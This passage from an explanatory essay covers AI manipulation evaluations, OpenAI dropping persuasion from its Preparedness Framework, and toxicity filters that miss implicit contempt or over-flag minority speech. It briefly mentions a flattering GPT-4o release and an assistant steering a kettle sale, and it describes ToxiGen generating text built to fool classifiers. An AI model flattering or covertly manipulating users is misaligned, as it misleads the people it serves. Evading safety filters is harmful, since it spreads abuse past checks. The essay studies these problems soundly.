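These experiments can't show whether a model has reached the threshold. The researchers kept the stakes below "significant harm" because it would be unethical to injure participants, and nobody could lose more than a bonus of a few dollars. King (2026) acknowledges in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, her summary of the research for Google DeepMind, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Someone has to judge how a shifted preference for an invented supplement relates to severe harm in the world. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on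 internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The count of manipulative cues has a narrower problem. It covers eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list doesn't include flattery or describing one product more fully than the rest, so the kettle assistant could sell the kettle this way and still score zero.

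### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first, beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced it and left persuasion out. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

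OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, with measures including its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a "research category", the framework's term for a possible severe risk that needs more study.

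Both companies' positions have merit. Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that a model's skill at arguing does not reliably predict its effect on users, because the subject may rarely come up. A test before release measures that skill but not how often people encounter it. Monitoring real use could measure both, and it suits cases where a customer breaks the rules, for example by running a covert campaign. It is less suited to a slant in the model itself, which appears in ordinary conversations where no customer has broken the terms of use.

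The flattering version of GPT-4o came out about ten days after the new framework. The old persuasion category would probably have missed it too, since a model can flatter people without being any better at arguing.

### Why filters miss hints

A toxicity filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. If most of the harmful examples contain slurs, the filter can do well by looking for slurs. It may also learn to treat the names of minority groups as warning signs, because they often appear in abuse. It then lets polite contempt through and flags harmless sentences that mention a minority.

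ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, exposed both problems. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that ToxiGen's makers used a toxicity classifier to score possible continuations as a text generator wrote, which steered the generator towards sentences that are hard to classify. Several existing classifiers then did poorly at separating the toxic sentences from the harmless ones.

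Researchers have also tried to stop models from writing such text in the first place. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested a method called DExperts on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It uses two helper models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Before GPT-2 chooses each word, the method adjusts that word's probability:

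new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^1.5

Suppose GPT-2 gives an insult a probability of 2%, the expert gives it 1% and the anti-expert 4%. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is ¼, and ¼ to the power of 1.5 is ⅛, so the insult falls to 0.25% before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. A sentence claiming that most members of some group are poor because they "don't value education" is harder to suppress. Each of its words is common in harmless text, so the expert and anti-expert may give them similar probabilities, which keeps the ratio near 1.

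The method reduced the share of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts that scored as toxic from about 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, 98.5% of continuations counted as safe. Surana and colleagues call this a "robustness gap", but the figure is hard to interpret because the scores came from Perspective API, itself an automatic toxicity classifier. The true share of safe text is lower if the classifier missed implicit toxicity, and some of the failures were harmless if it flagged text merely for naming minorities. The method also increased the time per reply from 0.2 seconds to 2.

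*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) intervened earlier, during training. It estimated which words in the training data pushed a model towards toxic output, then penalised the model for learning them. Deleting suspect material had worked badly in an earlier test, where removing half of the training data cut toxicity by only a third and made the model less fluent. The new method penalised about 2% of the words and reduced explicit and implicit toxicity by up to ten times. But the models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and an existing classifier chose the toxic examples that guided the search, so those examples could leave out kinds of contempt that the classifier doesn't recognise.

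### From undetected to harmful

Text that evades filters reaches more readers because nobody removes it. But the harm it does also depends on the effect of each text, which filters don't measure, so evading a filter doesn't by itself make a text a priority.

If a filter stops 99% of 1,000 slurs and 20% of 1,000 hints, 10 slurs and 800 hints get through. If each hint does a tenth as much harm as a slur, the hints that get through do eight times as much harm in total as the slurs that do. If each hint does only a thousandth as much, they do less than a tenth as much harm in total, even though the detection rates are the same.

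Detection and effect may also be related, since text can become harder to detect by becoming weaker. In the book experiment, the concealed sales pitch was both harder to notice and less effective.

Text that fools a filter also isn't necessarily subtle to a person. Almost anyone would see the contempt in the sentence about education. The filter misses it because it relies on the wrong words, and such a sentence might hurt or persuade as much as one with a slur in it. To find out, researchers could show randomly chosen readers hostile sentences that a filter had caught or missed, and compare the readers' distress and attitudes. Without such results, the fact that a text evades a filter is a good reason to study its effects, but it isn't evidence of harm.

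### What over-filtering costs

A stricter filter catches more hints but also blocks more harmless text. Surana and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks the word "kill" and so prevents a discussion of killing cancer cells. These mistakes are harder to avoid with subtle text, because people who complain about a slight usually have to repeat it. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot how to respond to "Someone of your background must find this challenging," which is a sentence the filter is meant to catch.

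A filter might also flag harmless messages in African American English if it is built on a model with the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. Rules against manipulation could similarly restrict honest arguments that appeal to emotion. A doctor's warning about smoking appeals to fear, and a campaign for famine relief may appeal to guilt.

Some detectors have measured error rates, but these depend heavily on the test. Akpinar and colleagues' best detector of risky chatbot behaviour was wrong about 14% of the labelled replies it flagged. That share would probably be higher in ordinary conversations, where the behaviour is rarer.

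When harmful text is rare, a filter that catches most of it can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose 1% of a million messages are demeaning, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 9,000 demeaning messages and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags are mistakes. If the wrongly flagged messages come mostly from people discussing discrimination or writing in a minority dialect, the filter silences many of the people it is supposed to protect.

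Calculating even that rate requires first agreeing on which messages are demeaning. The models tested by Lagos Rojas and colleagues were more likely than people to label a message a microaggression, so a developer who treated the models' labels as the correct answers would probably count some of the filter's false alarms as correct detections.
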